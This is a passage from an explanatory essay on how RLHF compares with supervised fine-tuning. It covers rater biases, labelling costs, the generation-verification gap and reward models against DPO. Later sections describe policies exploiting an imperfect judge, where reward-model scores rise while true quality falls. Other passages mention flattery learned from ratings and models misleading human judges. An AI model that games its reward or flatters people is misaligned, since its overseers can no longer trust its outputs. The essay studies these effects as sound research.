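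**Narrow examples.** A model fine-tuned on answers from a few writers who follow the same instructions, or from a single other model, will be as narrow as those answers if it fits them perfectly. The large drop in story variety after SFT and the behaviour of text-davinci-002 are both consistent with this, but neither isolates the data as the cause. Repeating SFT with the same prompts and a wider range of answers to each would test this explanation.

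**Chat formatting.** Developers usually train a model to answer inside a fixed layout that marks the user's and model's turns. The model may learn to associate a narrow style with that layout and keep more of its original variety elsewhere. The random-number tests only partly support this idea. Text-davinci-002 collapsed on two prompts written as a question or a conversation, but not on the imitation Python session or command line. Rewriting those last two prompts to look more like questions and answers did not cause a collapse. With so few prompts, the wording rather than the format could explain the difference. A better test would give the same model the same request with and without the chat layout.

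**Raters' taste for the familiar.** People may prefer text that reads like what they have often read before, even when it is no better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this *typicality bias* in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). A simple model adds a term to the reward:

R(y) = Q(y) + α log p₀(y),

where Q is the quality of the answer, p₀ is the reference model's probability, used as a stand-in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the target formula gives

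p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(Q(y)/β).

Among answers of equal quality, the bias favours those that were already more likely. If the three cat names were equally good and β were 0.1, a bias of α = 0.1 would square the reference model's probabilities and change 50/30/20 to 66/24/11. At α = 0.5, they would become 95/4/0.4.

A bias of this size would be hard to notice in the ratings. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is twice as likely under the reference model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the likelier answer 51.7% of the time at α = 0.1 and 58.6% of the time at α = 0.5. To estimate α, researchers can take pairs of equally correct answers and check how much more often raters prefer the likelier one. But equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear sentence is often both more predictable and better than a clumsy one, so a preference for clarity would look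 like bias.

Using language models as raters would not remove the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that such judges prefer text resembling their own output.

Typicality bias differs from the other two causes because it works through the reward. With this bias, even training that reached its target exactly would narrow the model among equally good answers. Narrowing can also happen without the bias. In the persona experiment, DPO reduced variety even though an automatic check set the rewards, so no rater could favour a familiar name.

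## Why train on ratings when people could write the answers?

Developers could pay people to write good answers and fit a model to them, without collecting any ratings. They start this way, with SFT, but then collect ratings for RLHF, partly because rating an answer costs less than writing one. The saving is large for short tasks. Another reason is that what people write may be a poor guide to what they would like to read, though there is less evidence for this than its prominence in lectures suggests.

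### What a written answer measures

Half of the writers in the grey cat example wrote Smoky, although people rate Ash higher. Some of them may prefer Smoky. Others may have written the first name that came to mind, and would have picked Ash if shown both. We can't tell these cases apart from the writers' shares, because a written answer depends on skill, effort and time as well as preference. A comparison depends much less on writing skill, since the rater only has to recognise the better name, but it does depend on the rater's skill at judging. The next section discusses how much easier judging is than writing.

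*CS336 Lecture 15*, a set of notes on Hashimoto's lecture, describes a class exercise in which participants wrote answers to instructions. Many were short of time and wrote brief answers with little effort. A model fitted to these answers would have learned to be brief, although the notes report that people who judge answers prefer the longer, more detailed one about 60–70% of the time.

Maximum likelihood also doesn't weigh mistakes by how bad they are. Sharma uses the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Suppose two models both give "fantasy" a probability of 60%, but the first puts the remaining 40% on "adventure" and the second puts it on "musical". Both have a log loss of 0.51 on that word, though "adventure" is a fair description and "musical" is wrong. A rater would tell them apart. Stiennon and colleagues similarly note that, in summaries, the loss doesn't distinguish an invented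 fact from a poor choice between synonyms. They add that it rewards a model for reproducing the bad examples in its data along with the good ones.

Even a very good human-written answer can teach a model a bad habit. The CS336 notes give the example of an expert answer that ends with a citation the model has never seen. The model may not learn the fact, but it can learn that good answers end with citations, and so start inventing them. Raters judge the model's own answers, so they can mark down an invented citation if they check it.

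### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, what their choices imply they want. Inferring preferences from choices goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer behaviour. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. This inference requires her to be consistent, meaning that she never buys the second basket when she could afford the first.

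The distinction between stated and revealed preferences does not map well onto the one between written answers and ratings. A written answer can be a statement about what a good answer looks like, but it is also behaviour. The writer chose this text over others she could have produced for the same fee, and her choice partly reveals how much effort she thought the fee was worth.

A rater paid to compare two answers has no stake in her choice, because she earns the same whichever she picks and doesn't have to use it. Economists usually count such hypothetical choices as stated preferences. She can also choose only between the two answers shown, so if both are bad, her choice reveals little about what she wants.

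Records of product use come closer to revealed preference. Someone who acts on the answer to her own question has something to lose if it's wrong, so her choice to keep or abandon it is evidence of what she prefers. Even then, she may keep a wrong answer because she hasn't noticed the error. Published work has mostly relied on paid raters. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models, states that the fine-tuning data include no Meta user data. In *AlpacaFarm*, a study of how to simulate human raters, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used conversations from a public demonstration of their chatbot to design test questions, not to learn what users preferred.

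Researchers also differ on whose preference a rating measures. Dubois and colleagues model each label as a noisy choice that reflects the rater's own hidden reward, an approach close in form to revealed preference. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary themselves and hired labelers to apply that definition, so a labeler who followed different tastes was making a mistake. The two projects are closer in practice, because Dubois and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time on a qualification test.

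### Summaries that beat the ones they were trained on

Many Reddit posts include a short summary by the poster. Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fitted models to them. They trained some of these models further on labelers' comparisons, then asked labelers to choose between the models' summaries and the posters' own.

Labelers preferred the summaries of the feedback-trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the posters' own in 61% of comparisons. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to fit the posters' summaries, in 43%. A model that matched the posters' distribution perfectly and sampled from it would win half the time. The feedback-trained model did better than the people whose writing it had started from, which distribution fitting alone doesn't aim to do.

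The larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of comparisons after the researchers adjusted for length. Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, giving the top score to 45% of this model's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from a fitted model of the same size.

These results are good evidence that training on ratings can make a model better than its examples, but weaker evidence that people don't write what they prefer, because the writers and the raters were different people with different aims. The researchers judged a summary by how well it served a reader who could not see the post, and a poster had no reason to write for such a reader. One young man, asking for advice about a first date at the beach, described himself in his summary as terrified. The feedback-trained model called him a bit nervous and excited,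 and it mentioned the bicycle ride. A labeler might well prefer the model's version. The young man might too, but nobody asked him to compare the two.

The human summaries may also have been easy to beat. When the researchers turned to news articles, their labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary supplied with it.

### Professional writers against a model

The models' advantage might shrink against better writing. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, first examined the summaries that researchers had been using as references. In one widely used set, from the BBC, raters judged only 37% of the summaries faithful to the article. The people who built the dataset had used the bold opening of each article as a summary of the rest, instead of having summaries written for training.

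Poor examples made one OpenAI model's summaries less faithful. Raters judged 97% of its summaries of BBC articles faithful when it had only an instruction to follow, but 77% when its prompt contained five of the reference summaries. This supports the view that a model that imitates examples also picks up their faults, but a developer could respond by buying better examples instead of training on ratings.

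Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers who had experience with blog posts and product descriptions, and paid them $4 to summarise an article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. They compared the writers with Instruct Davinci, apparently the same text-davinci-002 that favoured the number 97. The model tended to exceed word limits, so they asked it for 25 words and got about 50. In the final comparison, the writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0.

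The summaries differed in style. The passages the model copied from the article averaged about 12 words, compared with about 2 for the writers. Six annotators, who didn't know which summary came from the model, each compared the same 100 pairs. Overall they liked the two sources equally, but individual annotators leaned different ways, and their agreement on which summary was better was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

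One of the six, who had also written summaries, used the same free style as the other writers, copying runs of only 2.5 words on average, but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this an "intriguing gap" between writing and evaluating. It is the study's most direct evidence that people don't write what they prefer, but it comes from one annotator. Random choices across 100 pairs would favour the model at least 57 times in about one case in ten. The human summaries also came from the whole group of writers, so the result doesn't show that this annotator preferred the model's work to their own.

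Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning from human feedback may have helped the model by exploiting the gap, but say this needs more analysis. If the model was text-davinci-002, ratings could have helped, but not through reinforcement learning, because OpenAI fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples.

Other comparisons from the period gave mixed results. *Llama 2* reports that answers sampled from the fine-tuned model were often as good as those its annotators had written by hand. Its developers concluded that they could move more annotation effort from writing to ratings. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people preferred summaries by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, to human ones only 35% of the time. Another model in that study, trained on versions of its own summaries that had been improved using 100 written comments from people,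 roughly matched the human summaries, at 51%. Written comments let people explain what is wrong with a summary instead of only picking the better of two.

All these models are old, and more recent teaching repeats the argument without newer measurements of the gap. Sharma's slides, for example, list "humans generate suboptimal answers" as a limitation of SFT, but illustrate the gains from RLHF with the 2020 Reddit study. A current model would probably do better against the same freelancers. That would strengthen the practical case for ratings, but it wouldn't show that writers dislike their own style. Testing that would require people to write answers without a language model and later judge them, unlabelled, against the alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot with metaphors suggests that writers who don't use a language model are now hard to find.

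### What does a comparison cost?

The CS336 notes give two motives for RLHF: expert answers are expensive to collect at scale, and judging answers is often cheaper than writing them. The payments in the two studies above give rough figures for these costs. Hashimoto co-wrote both studies, so they aren't independent of the lecture.

| Stage | What people did | Payment | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
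| Writing | Summarised a news article in about 50 words | $4 per article | $4.00 |
| Ratings for training | Compared two answers to each of 10,000 instructions | $3,000 | $0.30 |
| Ratings for testing | Compared two answers to each of 805 instructions | $242 | $0.30 |

For $3,000, a developer could buy 10,000 comparisons or 750 summaries. Summaries cost more almost entirely because they take longer. Zhang and colleagues estimated 12 to 15 minutes per summary, so $4 per summary works out to $16 to $20 an hour. Dubois and colleagues paid a median of $21 an hour, so 30 cents per comparison bought about 51 seconds. The tasks were different, however, and a rater who spends 51 seconds on an answer has little time to check facts.

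Slides from a talk on the project by Dubois and colleagues give a much higher price, $2,000 per 1,000 labels. At $2 each, a comparison would still cost half as much as a summary. The slides don't explain the difference, but the lower figure looks more reliable because it follows from both payments the paper reports.

A comparison is also cheap because it contains so little information: at most one bit, the amount in a single yes or no. If raters split 83/17 on a pair, one vote gives about a third of a bit about which answer the majority prefers. A 50-word summary contains far more, though much of it concerns wording that nobody cares about. Price per item therefore doesn't show which kind of data is better value.

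Dubois and colleagues trained models starting from LLaMA 7B and asked people to compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

| Training | Example answers | Comparisons | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 0 | 0 | 6.5% |
| SFT | 10,000 | 0 | 44.3% |
| SFT | 52,000 | 0 | 40.7% |
| SFT, then imitation of the winning answers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 37.9% |
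| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 55.1% |

Example answers produced most of the improvement, so ratings don't replace them. But another 42,000 examples brought no gain, while 10,000 comparisons added about 11 percentage points. That gain came from training a reward model on the comparisons and maximising its score. Fitting the model to the preferred answers didn't improve it.

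A language model wrote the example answers, so the table can't show how well more human writing would have worked. Models can rate answers cheaply as well as write them. Dubois and colleagues paid $12 per 1,000 comparisons for ratings from GPT-4 and other models, instead of $300 for human ratings, and the models agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). If models do both jobs, the price of human labour is no longer a reason to prefer ratings.

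### Length, flattery and inconsistent choices

People tend to rate longer answers higher. In the same study, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 278 characters to about 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but it capped answers at 300 tokens.) Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the project, published two examples in its announcement. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named five in one sentence. The reward-trained model listed and explained each one, which many readers would find more useful. Asked for its opinion of ChatGPT, the reward-trained model wrote a longer and more enthusiastic paragraph that listed natural language processing twice among the possible applications. The centre says it doesn't know how much of the improvement came from style rather than correctness.

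A length limit can have a large effect on a model's standing. Dubois and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and simulated raters preferred it to text-davinci-003 in 61% of cases. Without the limit, and with slightly different simulated raters, ChatGPT won 89%. Their reward-trained model scored 47% in the first test and 44% in the second. Some of ChatGPT's extra text was probably useful, so the 28-point rise doesn't measure only bias toward longer answers.

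Researchers can answer this objection by controlling for length, as both summarisation studies did. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained only about a third of the gap between their feedback-trained and fitted models at 6.7 billion parameters. Even that third may not all be bias, because the feedback-trained summaries improved most in how much of the post they covered, and covering more usually takes more words.

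Flattery is harder to separate from quality. Sharma lists flattery and the overuse of emojis among the faults that come from unreliable human preferences, but gives no measurement of flattery. Researchers could measure its effect by showing raters two answers that differ only in whether they praise or agree with the person asking. The raters would have to be the people who asked, because praise for a stranger's essay is unlikely to sway a paid rater much. Data from product use, which come closer to revealed preference, may therefore be more affected by flattery than paid comparisons.

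A small bias of either kind matters more in RLHF than in distribution fitting because, when β is low, a slight majority preference among raters can make the model give the preferred kind of answer almost every time. A model fitted to written answers also learns their flattery, emojis and padding, but it reproduces them about as often as the writers used them.

Raters are also inconsistent, which violates a requirement of Samuelson's method. In Dubois and colleagues' data, a person's label disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time. When the researchers trained on human labels, people's preference for the model rose at first and then fell, even as its score from the reward model kept rising. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were far more consistent, performance as judged by GPT-4 never fell. The decline returned when the researchers used a mixture of simulated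 raters and reversed a quarter of their labels at random. This is good evidence that noise in ratings creates errors that a policy can exploit.

But more consistent labels did not produce the best model. When people compared the finished models with text-davinci-003, the model trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on the deliberately noisy labels won 43%, about the same as SFT alone.

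## Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

Comparisons are cheaper to collect than written answers, but they are useful only if raters judge reliably, which depends on whether judging takes less skill than writing. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a person or model judges answers and how well it produces them. This gap varies greatly from task to task. Some researchers also use it to explain why training through a reward model often works better than fitting a model directly to the same comparisons.

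### A Sudoku and the conjecture that P ≠ NP

In a small Sudoku, the solver fills a 4×4 grid with the digits 1 to 4 so that every row, column and 2×2 block contains each digit once. Checking a finished grid only requires reading its 12 rows, columns and blocks. Solving is harder because a wrong digit may not cause a conflict until several cells later, when the solver has to go back. As grids get larger, checking time grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the worst-case time for every known general solving method grows exponentially.

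A problem is in *P* if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and in *NP* if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku on grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the distinction between P and NP as showing that solving many problems is "provably harder" than checking their solutions.

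The conjecture concerns how time grows with size, so it doesn't apply to any single puzzle. Only 288 finished 4×4 grids exist, and a program can try them all instantly. The conjecture also covers only problems that have an exact and quick test for a correct solution. Nobody has such a test for an essay, and raters often disagree about which of two texts is better. A person judging career advice may need most of the knowledge required to give it, or may have to wait ten years for the result. In some tasks, checking is most of the work of finding an answer. A chess player confirming that a move is best has to examine the alternatives, just as she would to find it.

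For essays and advice, P ≠ NP is only an analogy, so only measurement can show whether judging them is easier than writing them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational gaps, as in Sudoku, from factual gaps, where someone recognises a name she couldn't recall, and aesthetic gaps, where a reader recognises great prose that she couldn't write. Only computational gaps are linked to complexity theory.

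### A definition that researchers can measure

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap by what a judge's scores would do for a model's answers. Let p be the model that produces answers to a prompt, J(p) their average true quality, and s(y) the judge's score for answer y. A weight function w turns scores into weights, which give a new distribution:

p_w(y) ∝ p(y) w(s(y)), and gap = J(p_w) − J(p).

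The simplest weight is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, which discards the answers that the judge rejects. The weight exp(s/β) gives the target distribution of RLHF with a KL penalty. With that weight, the gap is how much RLHF would improve true quality if training reached its target.

Suppose a model solves a Sudoku in 20% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct grids and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 26% of all attempts, and 69% of the accepted grids are correct, so the gap is 49 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a *relative* gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room for improvement. Here it is 49 out of 80, or about 62%.

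This definition differs from the everyday one. Suppose a solver gets 20% of grids right, and a judge accepts 10% of the correct grids and 10% of the incorrect ones. The judge's verdicts are right 74% of the time, because most grids are wrong and it rejects most grids. It looks much better than the solver, but its verdicts are useless for choosing between grids, so the gap is zero under this definition.

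Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each prompt from models that had only been pre-trained, then had each model judge its own answers. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for Qwen-2, a family of open models. The trivia column uses the better of two filtering methods.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia answers correct | Gain from self-judging | 4×4 Sudokus correct | Gain from self-judging |
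|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Trivia showed almost no gap at any model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little basis for judging an answer. The Sudoku result is more surprising. A program can easily check 12 groups of digits, yet only the largest models checked grids well enough to help. For the 72-billion-parameter model, checking roughly tripled the share of correct grids. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked Sudokus. Whether judging is easier for a particular model therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on the task.

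When they used different models to produce and to judge, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger producer narrowed it, since a strong producer's mistakes are harder to spot. They also repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance of at least one correct answer rose for a few attempts but fell for many. One likely reason, they write, is that the model fails to recognise correct answers that it rarely gives. Training then narrows the model because those answers are discarded along with the wrong ones.

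### Why should a reward model help at all?

A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons in its training data, and it later scores new answers that no person has judged. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that processing data can lose information about their source but never add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why developers should then fit a reward model and train a policy against it when they could fit the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does.

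They prove that under ideal assumptions the two routes lead to the same policy. Any policy p defines a scoring rule, R(x,y) = log p(y|x), which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. One route puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and chooses the policy p̂ that makes the observed comparisons most probable. The other first fits a separate reward model to the same data with the same loss. If the possible reward models are exactly these scoring rules, the best one is R̂ = log p̂. Maximising its score plus an entropy bonus of weight 1 then gives a policy proportional to exp(R̂), which is p̂ again.

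A second theorem replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, which makes the direct route DPO. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation, and the second also assumes that the policy can represent the solutions. In practice, reward models and policies are nearly the same network, so one might expect the two routes to perform about equally well.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews several studies in which DPO on a fixed set of comparisons did worse than versions that collect fresh comparisons as the model changes. Swamy and colleagues wanted to know whether the difference would remain if everything else were held equal.

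### The summarisation experiment

They used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model with SFT on about 117,000 summaries. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons (the *offline* route). They trained another copy as a reward model on the same comparisons, adding only a layer that outputs a single score.

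For the *online* route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as the winner and loser of a new training pair. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings as before, so the two routes differed only in their training pairs. This is a simple form of online training, because they sampled the summaries once at the start instead of continually.

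GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the results on 600 held-out posts, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The online route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline route's, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they trained on ever smaller fractions of the human data. With 600 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Running the online step on a finished DPO model also improved it, without new human judgements. The online models also did better on the mathematical objective that both routes are meant to optimise, so the result doesn't depend only on GPT-4o's judgements.

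### Which explanations survive?

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations before proposing their own. One is that the offline model strays too far from its reference model. But both routes used the same penalty, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap. Another is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even when they carry no new information. The researchers tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts in the online step, and the win rate barely rose.

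A reward model might also make better use of varied data than a policy does. To test this, Swamy and colleagues collected a narrow dataset, sampling pairs only from the SFT model and using GPT-4o to choose the winners. The online step still improved the DPO model. Another possible explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues confirm this, but they also found that reward models were more accurate on familiar data, which itself needs explaining.

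The remaining explanation is that a model learns more from feedback on its own current answers. Swamy and colleagues reject this mainly by arguing that the feedback can't contain anything new, because it comes from a reward model trained on the old data. One of their own results makes the explanation harder to dismiss.

When the original pairs already came from the SFT model, an online step that started from that model did no better than offline DPO. We would expect this if the benefit came from training on the model's own answers, because both methods did that here.

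### A simple judge narrows the search

Their own answer assumes that a good judge is a simpler function than a good writer. A reward model scores a whole answer once, whereas a policy has to choose every token while accounting for all the ways the answer might continue. In the Sudoku, the judge only has to check whether a finished grid obeys the rules, while the solver has to work out which digits in each empty cell still allow a valid grid. Calculating the best policy from the reward requires solving a hard planning problem.

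Swamy and colleagues then assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons therefore tends to produce a simple one. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under that reward model, so the two steps together search only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Offline training searches all policies and needs more data to find a good one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the policy can represent the solution, RLHF with a simple reward model gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to this smaller set. In this explanation, RLHF creates no new information, but its preference for simple reward models acts as an extra assumption, which helps when it is true.

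There is some evidence that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

The explanation also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. The online step raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
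- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge that knew the human summary could simply copy it out, so judging is as hard as writing. The online step brought no improvement.

Both results fit the prediction, but each change altered more than the gap. Two-word summaries leave less room for variety among the 25 samples, so ranking them may achieve little however good the judge is. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been bad at guessing the human summary. Their explanation also implies that the online advantage should vanish with enough human data, but it showed no sign of shrinking in their experiments. They reply that their dataset is probably far too small for that. This may be right, but it means the prediction is still untested.

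*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with policies that judge answers by their own log-probabilities. Like Swamy and colleagues, it finds that the policies judge less well, but it presents evidence that this is not because writing is harder than judging. The policies do worse especially when the wording of answers shifts, which suggests that the way they compute the score matters. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that using a separate reward model accounts for a substantial part of the online advantage, and argues that earlier comparisons neglected the reward model's quality. There is therefore better evidence that a separate reward model helps than there is for why it helps.

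There is also a theoretical reason to learn a judge when experts solve the same problem in different ways. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a robotics paper, summarises a result by Setlur and colleagues on this case. A policy that imitates n of the experts' solutions falls short of the experts by an amount that shrinks no faster than 1/√n, whereas the error of a learned judge shrinks roughly as 1/n. With a hundred times as much data, the first bound falls by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. The imitator's shortfall is larger when the experts' solutions vary more, because distribution fitting has to learn all of that variety, while a judge only has to learn what makes a solution good.

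### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between judging and producing answers for trivia, but Davidson and colleagues found one by tracking facts through training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

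All eight models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a time, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one but almost never name it. The gap tended to close as training continued, though it never closed in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. The gap reopened when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

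Commercial models showed similar patterns. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of professional basketball games from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. These percentages overstate the advantage of judging, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time and a guessed score almost never is. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, judging scores 0.68, still above the 0.50 for producing. Both were accurate for share prices, at least in recent years, and many more texts report those. For lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, producing and judging did not fully converge in any year.

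The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues gave the models wrong answers they had not produced, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model's own wrong answers are the hardest for it to reject because it already finds them plausible. RLHF also trains on the policy's own answers, so Song and colleagues' test is closer to RLHF when the same model produces and judges the answers.

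Models can also be worse at judging answers than at producing them. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one too. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A developer who used such a model as a judge would reward outdated answers that the model no longer gives.

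### When demonstrations do nearly all the work

Even a perfect judge may add little. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to diagnose faults in AI training jobs on GPUs. A program scored each diagnosis exactly, from 0 to 1 with partial credit. They had 1,200 example answers for SFT and used GRPO for reinforcement learning.

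| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Example answers only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Example answers, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Examples raised the score by about 52 points out of 100. Reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points on hard tasks, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68). Sagtani and Garg had fixed these comparisons in advance, and they covered the harder kinds of task.

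They suggest that the model's remaining mistakes were too consistent for GRPO, which learns nothing when all the answers to a prompt earn the same score. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model hadn't mastered, three separate attempts earned identical scores. A judge can only choose among the answers the policy produces, so it can't help much when the policy keeps making the same mistakes.

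The study covers one small model, one random seed and 60 training steps, and longer training might change the result. The conditions also favoured examples, because the program that generated the tasks had the correct answers. Perfect demonstrations therefore took no extra effort, and the developers could produce answers as easily as judge them. Comparisons added more in the study of chatbot answers described earlier, where further examples had stopped helping.

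### How much does an imperfect judge gain?

Some models produce answers that they can't reliably judge. *Post-training*, a set of lecture slides by Maddison (2025), describes a 2023 test in which researchers ask a model a question and then ask it, in a multiple-choice format, whether it prefers its own answer. Models don't always prefer their own answers. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2 7B solved some school mathematics problems, but filtering its answers by its own verdicts rarely helped. Maddison also lists two limits of human judges among the basic problems of RLHF: people can't evaluate difficult tasks well, and a model can mislead them.

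But a judge can be useful without being very good. Li and colleagues consider a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and a judge whose yes-or-no verdicts are right 90% of the time. If the policy makes two attempts and the judge picks one, the success rate rises to 97%. They prove that any judge better than chance helps if it is equally accurate on good and bad attempts and its errors are independent of the policy's. The independence assumption is doubtful when the same model produces and judges the attempts.

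For graded scores, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive a simple rule for best-of-N sampling, where the judge keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Let G be an answer's true quality and S the judge's score, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Assume that the answers are independent draws and that G and S follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. One can then write

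G = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of all the scores. It stands for everything about quality that the judge misses. The judge chooses by score alone, so its choice tells us nothing about Z, and the chosen answer's Z is zero on average. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

E[G of the chosen answer] = ρ × E[highest of N scores].

A perfect judge (ρ = 1) gains the whole of the last term, and an imperfect one gains ρ times as much. With 16 answers, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 improves quality by 0.88 standard deviations. That judge would have to choose among about 2,900 answers to match the perfect judge's 1.77.

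Real judges can do worse or better than the rule predicts. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests with short computer programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the ideal gain when choosing among 4,096 programs. In another test, language models that judged code had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the ideal gain with 32 candidates. Best-of-N depends on whether the judge ranks a good answer first, and the overall correlation can be a poor predictor of that.

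### Policies that exploit the judge

Under the normal distribution, a weak judge slows the rise in expected quality with N but never reverses it. In practice, quality can fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 in work on what they called reward model overoptimisation. As they optimised answers against a fixed reward model, its score kept rising, while a separate measure of true quality rose at first and then declined. The normal model can't produce this decline because it assumes that the judge's errors are the same at every score. If the highest scores come mostly from the judge's mistakes, a harder search finds more of those mistakes.

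Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the effect with tiny programs, whose true quality can be measured by running them. Their judge looked only at which instructions a program contained and how long it was. A random program matched 8% of the required outputs on average. The best of 2,048 programs, chosen by running them all, matched 83%. When the judge chose instead, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 10% by 2,048. Selection alone was enough to find the judge's errors, since the programs were random samples and none had been designed to deceive it.

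Reinforcement learning searches even harder, because the policy shifts towards whatever the judge rewards and then samples from there. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model with GRPO against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score rose while the reward from running the code fell by 90%. In another run, they kept refitting the reward model with true results for 10% of the answers, and the language model ended with six times as much true reward as the one trained against the fixed reward model. Refitting with a language model's verdicts, at equal cost, worked less well. These experiments were small, and they were in a field where a program can check whether an answer is right. For essays and advice, the new labels would have to come from people, who would need to notice the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

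## When is a single answer per prompt what we want?

Most people ask a model a question once and read one reply. A policy that always gives its best answer suits them, because sampling from a range of answers would sometimes give them a worse one. Spreading probability over several answers is useful when someone wants to choose among ideas, estimate how a population would respond, search for a solution over many attempts, or read the model's probabilities as degrees of confidence.

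### Answering well without copying the writers

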